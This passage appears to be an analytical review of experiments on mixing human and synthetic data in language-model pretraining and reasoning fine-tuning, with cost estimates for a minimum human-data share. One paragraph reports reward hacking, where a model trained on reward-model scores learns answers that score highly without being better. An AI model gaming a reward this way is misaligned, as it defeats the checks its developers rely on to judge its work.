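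The most systematic study of synthetic reasoning data may be *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, which describes more than 1,000 controlled experiments behind OpenThoughts3, a dataset of 1.2 million examples. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the dataset scored 53 percent on the 2025 AIME, compared with 38 percent for a model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from its own system. Models wrote every answer in the experiments, even when a human answer already existed, so this study too doesn't show how human solutions would have compared.

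### Human and model solutions to the same problems

A fair test trains identical models on human and model solutions to the same problems. Singh and colleagues ran one with about 5,000 MATH problems and one correct solution to each, and the model solutions still gave better results. The test could include only problems the model had solved, which left out about a third of the collection, presumably the hardest part. Human solutions might be most useful for those problems, because the model has no correct solutions of its own to learn from.

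In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested several subjects and models. They took problems that came with human solutions and had Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model write its own solutions. They also had it paraphrase the human solutions, keeping them correct and adding no details. Then they fine-tuned smaller models on each version.

In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) used only 50 problems but put far more effort into the human solutions. Volunteers who had competed in mathematics contests wrote out their reasoning in detail. They then produced three more versions, adding features such as false starts and simplified special cases. The model solutions came from QwQ-32B-Preview, which reasons at length before answering. Du and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter base model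 on each set and tested it on 256 recent contest problems.

| Experiment and model | Human solutions | Human solutions reworked by a model | Model solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues, MATH, Gemma 2B | 17% | 20% | 23% |
| Chandra and colleagues, MATH, Gemma 9B | 30% | 37% | 34% |
| Chandra and colleagues, Python, Gemma 2B | 22% | 28% | 29% |
| Chandra and colleagues, Python, Llama 8B | 40% | 45% | 49% |
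| Chandra and colleagues, Python, Qwen 1.5B | 28% | 46% | 47% |
| Du and colleagues, contest problems, Qwen 32B | 4–6% | 8–10% | 19% |

In every row, the model solutions gave better results than the original human solutions. On grade-school mathematics, where Chandra and colleagues trained on just 594 examples, Llama 8B scored 39 percent with human solutions and 58 percent with model solutions. The largest gaps are too big to be chance, but a difference of 3 or 4 points could be, because the tests had only 500 problems for mathematics and 200 for Python, and the reported scores are the best from each training run. The Python sets also overlapped only partly, with the human solutions and the correct model solutions sharing 250 of 354 problems.

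In some of these tests, training on human solutions raised the models' scores little or not at all. Gemma 2B scored 17 percent on MATH after fine-tuning on thousands of human solutions, and the same with four worked examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning. For Llama 8B, both figures were 19 percent. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, the base model scored 5.4 percent with examples in its prompt and between 3.9 and 5.5 percent after training on the human solutions.

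Chandra and colleagues think that models learn more easily from text that resembles their own. At the start of training, Gemma 2B had a prediction error of 0.86 on the human MATH solutions and 0.57 on the model solutions. Setlur and colleagues found something similar when they compared two sources of synthetic data. They trained a model on solutions from the stronger models GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, had it generate its own solutions, and kept the ones with correct answers. Fine-tuning the base model on these worked as well as fine-tuning it on twice as much data from the stronger models.

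Toshniwal and colleagues got the opposite result, with the strong teacher ahead of the student by 7.8 points. This is probably because their student was an untrained base model, which often reached the right answer by bad reasoning, whereas the student in the other experiment had already learned from GPT-4 and Gemini. But in the OpenThoughts3 experiments, QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 even though it scored lower on the same tests.

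Resemblance to the model's own writing cannot fully explain the results of Du and colleagues. They also trained on thousands of solutions from an ordinary model that does not reason at length, which raised single-attempt accuracy to only about 12 percent. When they took the most common answer from 64 attempts, training on those solutions gave less than 15 percent, slightly below the 15.2 percent from the 50 human solutions in their first version. Training on the QwQ solutions gave 33.6 percent. The large advantage therefore came from long, exploratory reasoning, not from model-written text in general.

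People rarely write that kind of reasoning down. Du and colleagues point out that a person usually solves a problem first and writes up the solution afterward, often stating conclusions before the steps that led to them. A reasoning model records its steps as it goes. Human solutions might be more useful if people recorded their thinking as it happened, but the volunteers repeatedly tried to imitate this style and the scores did not improve.

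Other experiments confirm that the style of human solutions affects what a model learns. *REL* (2024) found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on AIME problems worked much better with human solutions that showed the full working than with the direct solutions provided with the contest. *Improving Large Language Model Fine-tuning for Solving Math Problems* (2023) found that solutions from PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions whose steps people had graded, worked much better than the original human solutions in MATH. The paper attributes this to the smaller reasoning steps in the PRM800K solutions.

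In the tests by Chandra and colleagues, paraphrasing recovered at least half of the difference between human and model solutions, and for Gemma 9B the paraphrased solutions scored highest of all. If a human-share rule had let developers count paraphrased solutions as human, they would have lost little performance in these tests. In the harder test by Du and colleagues, having a model edit the final human version recovered only about 23 to 38 percent of the difference. Apart from PaLM 2, whose size Google has not disclosed, none of the models in these matched tests had more than 32 billion parameters, so the differences could be larger or smaller in the strongest current systems.

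### When checking matters

The sample-check-train loop relies on checking solutions, but the K2 team did not verify most of the synthetic solutions in its pretraining data. This may have done little harm, because several experiments found that models can learn well from solutions that contain mistakes.

Toshniwal and colleagues started with solutions that had reached the right answer and used other models to remove those with bad reasoning. The filters removed 6 to 12 percent of the data, but models trained on what remained scored between 43.0 and 43.8 percent, compared with 43.6 percent for the unfiltered set. They then added bad solutions on purpose, which did little harm even when they made up as much as 20 percent of the data. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* similarly reports that none of the many methods tried for verifying and filtering answers produced a significant gain.

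Model solutions with wrong final answers can still be useful training data. In the MATH tests by Chandra and colleagues, Gemma 2B scored 19 percent after training only on such solutions, slightly above the 17 percent it scored after training on correct human solutions. The researchers read ten of the wrong solutions and found only minor problems in six. Of ten solutions with right answers, four were fundamentally flawed. The final answer was a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning, though these samples were very small.

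This tolerance has limits. Chandra and colleagues generated solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with solutions that had correct answers. Accuracy fell from 23 percent with no wrong solutions to 18 percent when they made up a quarter of the data, 14 percent at half and 8 percent when all were wrong. Correct answers also mattered more in Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target exactly. Models scored 34 to 38 percent after training on correct solutions and 16 to 21 percent after training on incorrect ones.

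How much a model's solutions need checking depends mainly on where the new knowledge comes from. In distillation, it comes from a stronger teacher, and most of the teacher's steps are sound even when its final answer is wrong. When a model learns from its own attempts, only the check shows which attempts were good. K2-Horizon's development fits this pattern, since its pretraining solutions went mostly unchecked, while in reinforcement learning a verifier scored the outcome of every attempt.

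Setlur and colleagues trained a model on more and more of its own solutions to a fixed set of problems, using a weak check that looked only at whether the final answer was correct. Performance leveled off, and on grade-school problems it eventually declined, because the check let through solutions with bad steps and the model learned to repeat them. They got better results by also using the incorrect attempts. For each one, they estimated the step after which the model was unlikely to recover, and trained the model to avoid that step. This worked about as well as training on eight times as many correct solutions.

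### Who writes the problems

People still supply the starting point for nearly all of this data. Singh and colleagues list the need for a human-collected set of problems as a limitation of their method, although 1,000 MATH problems were enough for a significant gain. OpenMathInstruct-2 grew out of about 15,000 problems in the training sets of MATH and the grade-school collection GSM8K. The model produced another 592,000 questions from these. About 3 million of the 14 million examples use an original human question, and the rest use a model's variation on one. If an example counted as human whenever a person had written the question, about 21 percent of the dataset would be human, although people wrote none of its solutions.

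Model-written questions appear to be about as useful as human-written ones. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* compared 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of mathematics questions and 14 of science questions by fine-tuning the same model on 31,600 examples from each source, with DeepSeek-R1 writing all the answers. The best model-written mathematics questions gave an average score of 58.8 percent on mathematics tests, and the best human-written ones gave 58.5 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. But those model-written questions came from OpenMathInstruct-2, so they were variations on human problems.

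A rule requiring people to write some of the problems would therefore reduce capability much less than one requiring them to write the solutions. The main difficulty would be finding enough varied human-written problems.

X-Coder is further removed from human tasks. It extracted features such as algorithms and data structures from 10,000 existing code examples, used a model to expand the list of algorithms from 27,400 entries to nearly 177,000, and then combined the entries into new tasks. These tasks had no known answers, so X-Coder ran several candidate solutions and took the most common output as correct. About 5 percent of the resulting tests were faulty, but reinforcement learning with them still added 4.6 points.

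Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, nearly removed people from the loop. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote short programs in the language Lua and predicted what each would print. An interpreter then ran each program to get the true output. If at least one of the model's four predictions was wrong, the program and its true output went into the training set. A model trained this way can learn even from problems it never solves, because the interpreter provides the answer. No stronger model took part, and the only human material in the loop was the Lua manual, which the model used for topics.

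In each of three rounds, Schröder trained the original model afresh on all the programs collected so far, which numbered 300, 900 and then 2,100. Accuracy on a new test of 2,340 programs rose from 8.3 percent to 8.7, 13.8 and then 16.7 percent. To check whether the repeated rounds were necessary, he also trained the model once on 2,100 programs that the original model had written. It reached 14.6 percent, and the 2.1-point difference from the third round was too small to be conclusive. Most of the improvement came from having more checked examples, whichever version of the model wrote them. Whether quality declines over many such rounds is a separate question, and the answer affects how much a reserved share of human data would help.

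### Tasks without a cheap check

The advantage of generated data is hardest to establish where no program can check whether an answer is good. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was excellent at mathematics but limited at writing and answering open questions. Its reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-solution. To produce the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, further fine-tuning that included writing tasks, and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered the model's test performance.

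For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek used reward models, which are trained to estimate how good an answer is. The reward model for helpfulness was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier DeepSeek model had compared each pair four times, and the company kept only the pairs with a clear winner. A reward model's scores are less reliable than a unit test. Given enough training, a model can find answers that score highly without being better, which is known as reward hacking. DeepSeek found that using preference scores for longer could lead to reward hacking, so it used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. It kept reward models out of its mathematics and coding training altogether.

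Programming is only partly checkable. Unit tests can confirm that a function returns the right values, but not that other programmers can understand and maintain it. Schröder's method roughly doubled a small model's score on predicting the output of short programs, but it gave no gain on tasks involving whole software repositories or with a 27-billion-parameter coding agent. Those tests used single configurations, and other methods may do better.

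Most pretraining text has no equivalent of a unit test either. A developer can have a model grade an essay or news report, but the grade is only another model's judgment, and a rephrased version may lose something the grade does not measure.

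## In general pretraining, what mix of human and synthetic text works best?

In general pretraining, a mixture of human and synthetic text usually works better than either alone. In the most systematic comparison, the best mix was about 70 percent human text and 30 percent rephrased text, although a mix with one-third human text did almost as well. The best share of human text depends on its quality and quantity, and on which model generates the synthetic text.

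### The largest controlled comparison

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, researchers at Meta and elsewhere trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The human text came from Common Crawl. A 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral wrote three kinds of synthetic text: web pages rephrased in encyclopedia style, web pages rephrased as questions and answers, and textbooks. For each textbook, the model read a web page, wrote an outline for a ten-chapter book, and then wrote each chapter from the outline alone.

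One source page was a shop listing for a Porsche engine part, with the product's name printed three times in a row. The encyclopedia-style version presented the same facts in tidy paragraphs. The question-and-answer version kept most of the facts but garbled one, giving the standard part 100 percent more cooling area than itself. The textbooks strayed much further from their sources. One outline was for a book about the Baltimore Orioles baseball team's spring training.

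The researchers trained models on each kind of synthetic text alone and in mixtures with web text, then measured the models' prediction error on new text.

| Synthetic text | 100% synthetic | 67% synthetic | 33% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased, either style | No real gain over web text | Clearly better than web text | Clearly better than web text |
| Textbooks | Clearly worse than web text | Worse than web text | Better than web text after about 20 billion tokens |

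To compare the mixtures over longer runs, the researchers fitted a curve to the results for each one:

error = B / D^β + E

D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that would remain however long training went on. B and β determine how much error is left to remove and how quickly more data removes it. Curves fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the error at 200 billion to within about 0.4 percent. A similar formula, with the number of parameters in place of D, predicted the results for the 3-billion-parameter models about as well.

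The formula can also be solved for the number of tokens a mixture needs to reach a given error:

D = (B / (error − E))^(1/β)

At larger data budgets, a mix of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same error as web text alone 5 to 10 times faster. A speedup of this size doesn't require a large difference in error. For example, if β is 0.3, B is the same for both, and E is 0.1 lower for the mixture, then the mixture needs about a quarter of the tokens to match a web-only model whose error is 0.2 above its E. It needs only a tenth when the web-only model's error is 0.1 above its E. The advantage therefore grows as training gets longer. The researchers extrapolated their curves to 8 trillion tokens, 40 times their longest run. The speedup counts only training tokens and leaves out the computing power needed to write the synthetic text.

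To find the best share more precisely, they trained about 400 more models on mixes with 0 to 100 percent synthetic text. For encyclopedia-style text, the best share was about 30 percent at every scale. For question-and-answer text, it fell from about 50 percent in small runs toward 30 percent in larger ones. Textbooks worked best at under 5 percent in small runs and at somewhat higher shares in large ones. But they tested no shares between 20 and 50 percent in this search, so 30 percent is an estimate from the points on either side. The good results at 33 percent in the main experiment support it.

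For rephrased text, mixes with 33 and 67 percent synthetic data performed similarly. The 67 percent mix did slightly better with more training data, while the 33 percent mix did slightly better with larger models and a fixed amount of data. Leading developers increase both model size and data at once, so these trends don't show whether the best synthetic share for them would be higher or lower.

Using a more capable model to rephrase text did not reliably improve results. Text rephrased by an 8-billion-parameter model gave better results than text from a 3-billion-parameter model, but text from a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion model's and was consistently worse in the encyclopedia style. The test only covered mixes with up to 20 percent synthetic text.

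### Unfiltered web text and missing subjects

Two features of the experiment limit how widely the 30 percent figure applies, and they probably bias it in opposite directions. First, the human text was unfiltered, whereas developers normally discard most of the raw web, as the K2 team did. Some of the benefit of rephrasing may have come from cleaning up pages like the Porsche listing, which a filter could have removed. If the human text had been well filtered, the advantage of synthetic text and its best share would probably both have been smaller.

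Second, the test sets left out code and mathematics. They covered 14 kinds of English text, including books, legal opinions and medical abstracts, plus a set of Wikipedia articles. Model-written data has its clearest advantage in code and mathematics, so a developer who cares about them would probably choose more synthetic text than this experiment suggests. The researchers also measured only prediction error, not whether the models answered questions or followed instructions better.

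The speedup reported in *BeyondWeb* depends heavily on the comparison text. DatologyAI reported that its rephrased data trained models up to 7.7 times as fast as open web text, but only up to 2.7 times as fast as the synthetic part of NVIDIA's Nemotron data. DatologyAI sells data preparation, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a large speedup. Its work for Arcee is better evidence of what it considers a good mix, because Arcee was a customer that was going to train a large model on it. About 40 percent of that mix was synthetic, close to the best share in the Meta experiment.

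### Models that write their own training text

In these comparisons, a model already trained elsewhere wrote the synthetic text, so the text could contain knowledge missing from the new model's own data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed that advantage in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* by having a 3-billion-parameter model write its own additional training text.

They first search the human text for pairs of related documents, such as a scientific paper and a program that implements it. They then train the model to write the second document of a pair when given the first. Finally, they give the model documents from the original collection and have it write a new companion for each. The new documents differ more from their sources than paraphrases would. Given a forum post about coffeehouses in San Diego, for example, the model wrote an essay on espresso machines and a promotional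 piece comparing the city with New York.

Yang and colleagues kept human text scarce. In the smaller experiment, the model trained on a total of 200 billion tokens, with 10 billion distinct human tokens available. In the larger one, it trained on a trillion, with 50 billion available. The baseline repeated the human text 20 times, and a third model trained on a much larger supply of human text.

| | 200 billion training tokens | 1 trillion training tokens |
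|---|---|---|
| Synthetic shares tested | 0, 12.5, 25, 37.5 and 50% | 0, 12.5 and 25% |
| Best synthetic share on most tests | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Average accuracy with repeated human text | 47.7% | 55.4% |
| Gain from adding synthetic text | 2.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Gain from much more human text | 5.5 points | 1.7 points |

Self-generated text gave a little under half the benefit of additional human text. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a later version of the work, extends the experiments to 6-billion-parameter models and reports closing up to 60 percent of the gap. Both versions suggest that a developer who can get more good human text should prefer it to this kind of self-generated text.

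The fall in the best synthetic share from 37.5 to 12.5 percent is hard to interpret because the larger experiment tested so few shares that its true optimum could be anywhere between zero and 25 percent. The best share also depends on the test. At the smaller scale, accuracy on most question-answering tests peaked at 37.5 percent synthetic text, while prediction error on two collections of ordinary text kept falling as the share rose to 50 percent, the highest tested.

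### Why the source of synthetic text changes the optimum

Yang and colleagues explain why the best mix differs for distilled and self-generated data. A strong teacher can write text that is cleaner and easier to learn from than the web, so a student often learns fastest from the teacher's text alone, though its progress slows as it approaches the teacher's level. When a model writes its own data, the text contains more errors than the human originals, so human text should make up most of the training data. Synthetic text becomes useful only once the model has learned most of what it can from repeated human text.

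Their training runs fit this account. The model trained with synthetic text did worse at first than the one that only repeated human text, but overtook it later, when repetition had stopped helping. An automated check also found factual errors in 15.1 percent of the synthetic documents from the smaller experiment and 8.7 percent of those from the larger one, compared with 1.8 percent of the human documents.

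A model can learn from rewrites of its own sources, even though they add no new facts. In his thesis, Yang gives the toy example of one passage that connects A with B and another that connects B with C. A model that reads both may learn those two connections without learning that A is connected with C, and a synthetic document can state that link. To test this, Yang had GPT-4 Turbo write 455 million tokens about the relationships among the people, places and things in about a million tokens of articles. After training on this text, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 56.2 percent of questions about the articles without access to them, up from 39.5 percent. When a much weaker model wrote the synthetic text, accuracy was lower, but adding more text raised it at the same rate as with GPT-4 Turbo's text, so the benefit did not come only from GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge.

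The difference between distilled and self-generated data matters most for developers of the strongest models, because they have no stronger model to use as a teacher. For general text, their situation is closer to that of Yang's self-taught model, and this favors a high human share. In mathematics and programming, automatic checks can partly make up for the lack of a teacher.

### When human text is very scarce

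The best synthetic share can be much higher when a developer has little human text and plenty of computing power. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, studied an extreme case in which a 300-million-parameter model had only 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on training time. They used Llama 3.1 8B to write up to 32 rephrased versions of each document.

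They drew training text from two streams, one with only human documents and the other with rephrased versions plus a copy of each original. Taking 75 percent of the training text from the second stream gave the best results in every experiment with ordinary rephrasing. Because that stream also contained originals, the human share was higher than 25 percent. It can be calculated from the average document lengths, which were 1,243 tokens for an original and 708 for a rephrased version.

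| Rephrased versions per document | Human share of training text | Best number of passes through the human stream |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 60% | 4 |
| 4 | about 48% | 8 |
| 8 | about 38% | 8 |
| 16 | about 32% | 16 |
| 32 | about 29% | 16 |

The best human share fell as the supply of varied synthetic text grew. With 32 synthetic versions, the model reached an error that would otherwise have required 1.48 times as much human text.

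Kim and colleagues got more from the same original documents by building "megadocs", long documents that keep related material together. One method joined all the rephrased versions of a document and put the original at the end. Another split the original into pieces and inserted model-written explanations of how each part led to the next. With 32 generated passages per document, the methods worked as well as having 1.64 and 1.80 times as much human text, respectively. The best human shares were only about 15 and 18 percent, and these results used the highest setting tested for the synthetic stream, so the best human share may have been even lower.

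Even here, dropping the human text hurt performance. In a test with two rephrased versions of each document, mixing in the human text accounted for about 70 percent of the improvement over the baseline.

These low human shares probably don't apply to a developer with trillions of tokens of human text. The best runs made 16 to 32 passes over their human text, whereas a developer with K2-Horizon's collection could fill half of a 30-trillion-token run by using its human text about twice. The results show what might happen if training runs kept growing but the supply of human text did not.

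Kim and colleagues doubt that their gains come mainly from the stronger model that wrote the synthetic text. The gains were larger for a student with 1.5 billion parameters, even though it was closer to its teacher. They also cite an earlier experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B rephrased a small set of articles and then trained on its own versions. Its accuracy on questions about the articles rose by 16.6 points, compared with at most 3.5 points from training repeatedly on the originals.

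### Models trained mostly on synthetic text

The best-known evidence for a very low human share comes from Microsoft's Phi models. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-billion-parameter model whose pretraining mix was 40 percent synthetic text, 15 percent rewritten web pages, 15 percent web pages, 20 percent code and 10 percent other sources such as books and academic papers. Some of the code was also synthetic, so people wrote between 25 and 45 percent of the mix if rewritten pages count as synthetic.

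Microsoft also trained 13-billion-parameter test models without any ordinary web text and compared them with its earlier Phi-3 model.

| Test | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half rewritten web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (HumanEval) | +12.1 points | +13.3 points |
| Mathematics (MATH) | +4.9 points | +8.1 points |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | +0.8 points | +0.3 points |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | −14.8 points | −7.7 points |

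The model without web text was better at programming and mathematics but much worse at recalling facts. Adding rewritten web pages recovered about half of the lost trivia score. Microsoft found that extra passes over its synthetic data helped more than new web pages, but it kept some web text in the final mix because models trained only on synthetic data recalled fewer facts and hallucinated more. Phi-4 is from 2024, and the Phi-3 model used for comparison had a different training recipe, so these figures are better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their exact size.

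In 2025, the French company Pleias released SYNTH, a dataset it made by having models turn about 50,000 Wikipedia articles into a large collection of questions, answers, reasoning and other exercises. Pleias trained a 321-million-parameter model entirely on this generated text, using fewer than 200 billion tokens, and reported that it performed as well as or better than other small models trained on far more data.

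SYNTH is good evidence that a small model can become useful without reading any human text directly. It is weaker evidence about the best mix, because the other models differed in design as well as data, and no otherwise identical model was trained partly on human text. Under a strict rule, SYNTH would be zero percent human, but much of it might qualify under a rule that counted text based on human sources, because people wrote the Wikipedia articles that supplied most of its facts.

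### What human text adds

The trivia scores in Microsoft's tests suggest that human text contributes most clearly by supplying a very large number of rarely mentioned facts. A model asked to write a textbook will mostly cover what is well known. It is unlikely to include the opening hours of a small museum or the career of a minor politician unless someone gives it a source that does.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that a model may learn almost none of the facts in a source that makes up too little of the training mix. They invented biographies of hundreds of thousands of people, with details such as birth date and employer, and mixed them with ordinary web text. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of the details when biographies were 30 percent of the mix, but about 80 percent of them when biographies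 were 40 percent. Below the threshold, longer training barely helped, even when each biography appeared hundreds of times.

Their explanation is that a model has limited room to store information and uses it where it reduces prediction error the most. A rare fact is worth storing only if it comes up often enough to compete with the general patterns of language. They derive a threshold for how often a fact must appear in the training mix:

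threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

M is the model's capacity, and α describes how quickly the model's error on web text falls as M grows. In experiments, the threshold fell roughly as M^−1.15, so a model twice as large could learn facts about 2.2 times as rare. Tests of three families of public models on questions from Wikipedia showed a similar relationship.

Gu and colleagues' result suggests that models could miss more rare facts as the human share shrinks, although the study did not compare human with synthetic text and the facts it added were themselves artificial. Suppose a fact appears once in every 10 million tokens of human text and never in the synthetic text. It would appear about once in every 17 million training tokens if the human share were 60 percent, and about once in every 33 million if the share were 30 percent. A model whose threshold for learning a fact is once in 25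 million tokens would learn it from the first mix but not the second, however long it trained.

Rephrasing avoids this loss if the new versions keep the fact. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues added very short summaries of real Wikipedia biographies, with only the name, birth date and occupation, while keeping biographies at 10 percent of the mix. The model learned up to 20 times as many birth dates. Discarding half of the biographies, so that the rest appeared more often, raised the number about fourfold. A developer with a small share of human text may teach rare facts better by repeating a narrower selection more often, although a wider selection usually gives better predictions of general text.

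Yandex's experiments with encyclopedia pages also suggest that originals and rewrites work best together. The gains from rewriting shrank in longer runs until Yandex rewrote many more documents. They may have shrunk because the first set of pages had become too small a part of the mix. That would fit the threshold result, but the experiments don't establish the cause.

Human text also has a wider vocabulary and range of subjects. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* counted individual words and symbols and found a slightly narrower range in the synthetic text than in web text. Models made larger errors on words and symbols that were common in the test sets but rare in their training data, including some Danish and Turkish words. No single source covered everything, which may be one reason mixtures did better. But breadth alone was not enough. Of all the training sets, Common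 Crawl had word frequencies closest to those of the test sets, yet models trained only on it did worse than models trained on a good mixture.

### Where the optimum lies

If rephrased text counts as synthetic, the human share that worked best or that developers chose ranges from less than a third to almost nine-tenths. The rows for Phi-4, Trinity Large and K2-Horizon show developers' choices, which are weaker evidence of the best mix than controlled comparisons but come from larger models.

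| Source | Conditions | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* | Unfiltered web text, rephrased by another model | about 70% |
| Yang and colleagues, 200 billion tokens | Filtered web text, self-generated additions | 62.5% |
| Yang and colleagues, 1 trillion tokens | Filtered web text, self-generated additions | 87.5% |
| Kim and colleagues, ordinary rephrasing | Very little human text, 32 rephrased versions of each document | about 29% |
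| Phi-4 | Emphasis on reasoning | 25–45% |
| Trinity Large | General model | about 60% |
| K2-Horizon | General model with much mathematics and code | about 31% |

K2-Horizon's mix is useful evidence because its developers chose it by the benchmark scores they predicted at full scale. Web text was still the largest category, even though they had plenty of synthetic mathematics and code. Such predictions can miss abrupt changes, however. Gu and colleagues warn that a small model may learn nothing from a source that a larger one would learn well, so tests on small models could undervalue text rich in rare facts.

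For general English text, the best human share is probably between one-third and two-thirds when the synthetic text is rephrased and the developer has plenty of human text. It is likely higher when the model must write its own additions, and lower when mathematics and code count for much of the score. The evidence that results vary little within this range comes mainly from the Meta experiment, where rephrased mixes with 33 and 67 percent human text had similar errors. With textbook-style data, a mix with 33 percent human text did clearly worse than one with 67 percent. Even for rephrased text, making up a small difference in error can take a lot of additional computing power.

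A floor of 30 percent human text would be just below the flat range for rephrased text, and a 50 percent floor would be inside it. The advantage of mixing disappears somewhere between 33 percent human text and none, but the Meta researchers tested no shares in that range, so their results do not show how far the human share can fall before performance suffers.

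## How large would the cost be at a given human share?

A 30 percent human share at every stage of training would have a fairly small effect on capability if the extra human data did no harm. A developer that divided its training between stages as K2-Horizon's developer did would need at most about 7 percent more computing power, which would delay it by roughly two weeks at the current pace of growth. A developer that spends half of its computing power on reinforcement learning would need up to about 26 percent more, a delay of a little under two months. No published study appears to have measured this effect, so these figures are original calculations from simple assumptions. The most doubtful assumption is that human examples do no harm in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, because in some experiments they made models much worse.

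### Adding human data

If the required human share h is no higher than the unforced share h\*, the developer changes nothing and the cost is zero. If the floor binds, the simplest response is to keep all the synthetic data and add human data until the share reaches h. A developer that would have trained on T tokens has (1 − h\*) × T synthetic ones, and under the rule these can make up at most 1 − h of the new total. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens for a model of a given size, so:

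compute multiplier = (1 − h\*) / (1 − h)

For a developer that would otherwise use no human data, a floor of 10 percent gives a multiplier of 1.11, a floor of 30 percent gives 1.43, and a floor of 50 percent gives 2. For a developer that would use 55 percent human data anyway, a floor of 70 percent gives 0.45/0.30, or 1.5.

These figures are upper limits as long as the developer can obtain the human data and the data does not harm the model. They hold even if the added human tokens teach the model nothing, because it still trains on all the synthetic data it would have had without the rule. The formula also limits how far the multiplier can rise over time. For a 30 percent floor, it cannot exceed 1.43, even if developers come to prefer using no human data.

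### Replacing synthetic data

A developer could instead keep the total number of tokens fixed and replace some synthetic data with human data. Let one human token be worth e synthetic tokens for improving capability. The average token in a mix with human share h is then worth 1 − h + e × h synthetic tokens, and the multiplier is:

compute multiplier = (1 − h\* + e × h\*) / (1 − h + e × h)

Suppose h\* is zero, e is 0.2 and the floor is 30 percent. Effective data falls to 0.70 + 0.06, or 76 percent of what it was, so the developer needs 1/0.76, or 1.32, times as much data to make up the loss. If human tokens are worth nothing, e is zero and the developer needs 1/0.70, or 1.43, times as much data, the same as if it kept all its existing data and added human tokens until they made up 30 percent of the total. If human tokens do harm, e is negative and the developer needs more than that.

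| Floor, with h\* = 0 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.2 | e = 0 | e = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.32 | 1.43 | 1.82 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

At low floors, even harmful data costs little. At 50 percent, the difference between useless and harmful data doubles the cost.

### Why one exchange rate is not enough

A constant e cannot describe general pretraining. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, models trained about as fast on rephrased text alone as on web text alone, which would make e equal to 1. If e were constant, every mixture would then have done equally well, but some did much better. Models evidently learn different things from human and rephrased text, so the value of each depends on how much of the other the model gets.

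A floor just above h\* reduces capability less than the formulas suggest. At the best mix, a developer gains about as much from one more human token as from one more synthetic token, or it would have changed the mix. A small move away therefore reduces capability by almost nothing, and each further point reduces it more. In the Meta experiment, the ceiling for going from 33 to 67 percent human text is a multiplier of about 2, yet the two rephrased mixes had similar errors. This argument doesn't apply when h\* is zero, because human tokens may then be worth much less than synthetic ones from the start.

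The value of a token also changes with scale. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on fresh text plus either repeats or paraphrases of it. They fitted the results with:

error = E + A / N^α + B / (D + η × D′)^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of fresh tokens, and D′ the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens. Each extra token counts as η fresh ones. The value of η starts near 1 and falls as D′ grows, so the extra tokens can add only a limited amount. For a 600-million-parameter model with 20 fresh tokens per parameter, the fitted constants imply that repetition can add the equivalent of at most about 4 times the fresh data, and paraphrasing about 0.7 times. Both limits are lower for larger models and larger datasets.

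If a developer meets a floor by repeating human text, e therefore falls with every pass. By contrast, Qin and colleagues extrapolate that paraphrasing stops helping models of 7 billion parameters or more when fresh data is plentiful. If so, a large developer would lose almost nothing by replacing paraphrases with new human text. But their paraphrases came from a model with only 1.7 billion parameters. Arcee and the K2 team trained far larger models on trillions of rephrased tokens, which suggests that good paraphrases remain useful at scale.

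A single value of e also hides differences between skills. A token of human text may be worth several synthetic tokens for learning rare facts but almost nothing for learning to solve contest problems, so the same minimum human share could raise scores on the first and lower them on the second.

### From computing power to months

If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, a compute multiplier corresponds to a delay of:

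delay in years = ln(multiplier) / ln(g)

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six.

| Compute multiplier | Delay at g = 5 | Delay at g = 4 | Delay at g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | 0.8 months | 0.9 months | 1.4 months |
| 1.32 | 2.0 months | 2.4 months | 3.6 months |
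| 1.43 | 2.7 months | 3.1 months | 4.7 months |
| 1.5 | 3.0 months | 3.5 months | 5.3 months |
| 2 | 5.2 months | 6.0 months | 9.1 months |

Recent spending roughly supports the higher rates. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute spending is growing by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI. Chip performance per dollar has been rising 49 percent a year, so this spending could buy 4.5 to 6 times as much computing power each year, although some of it goes to serving customers.

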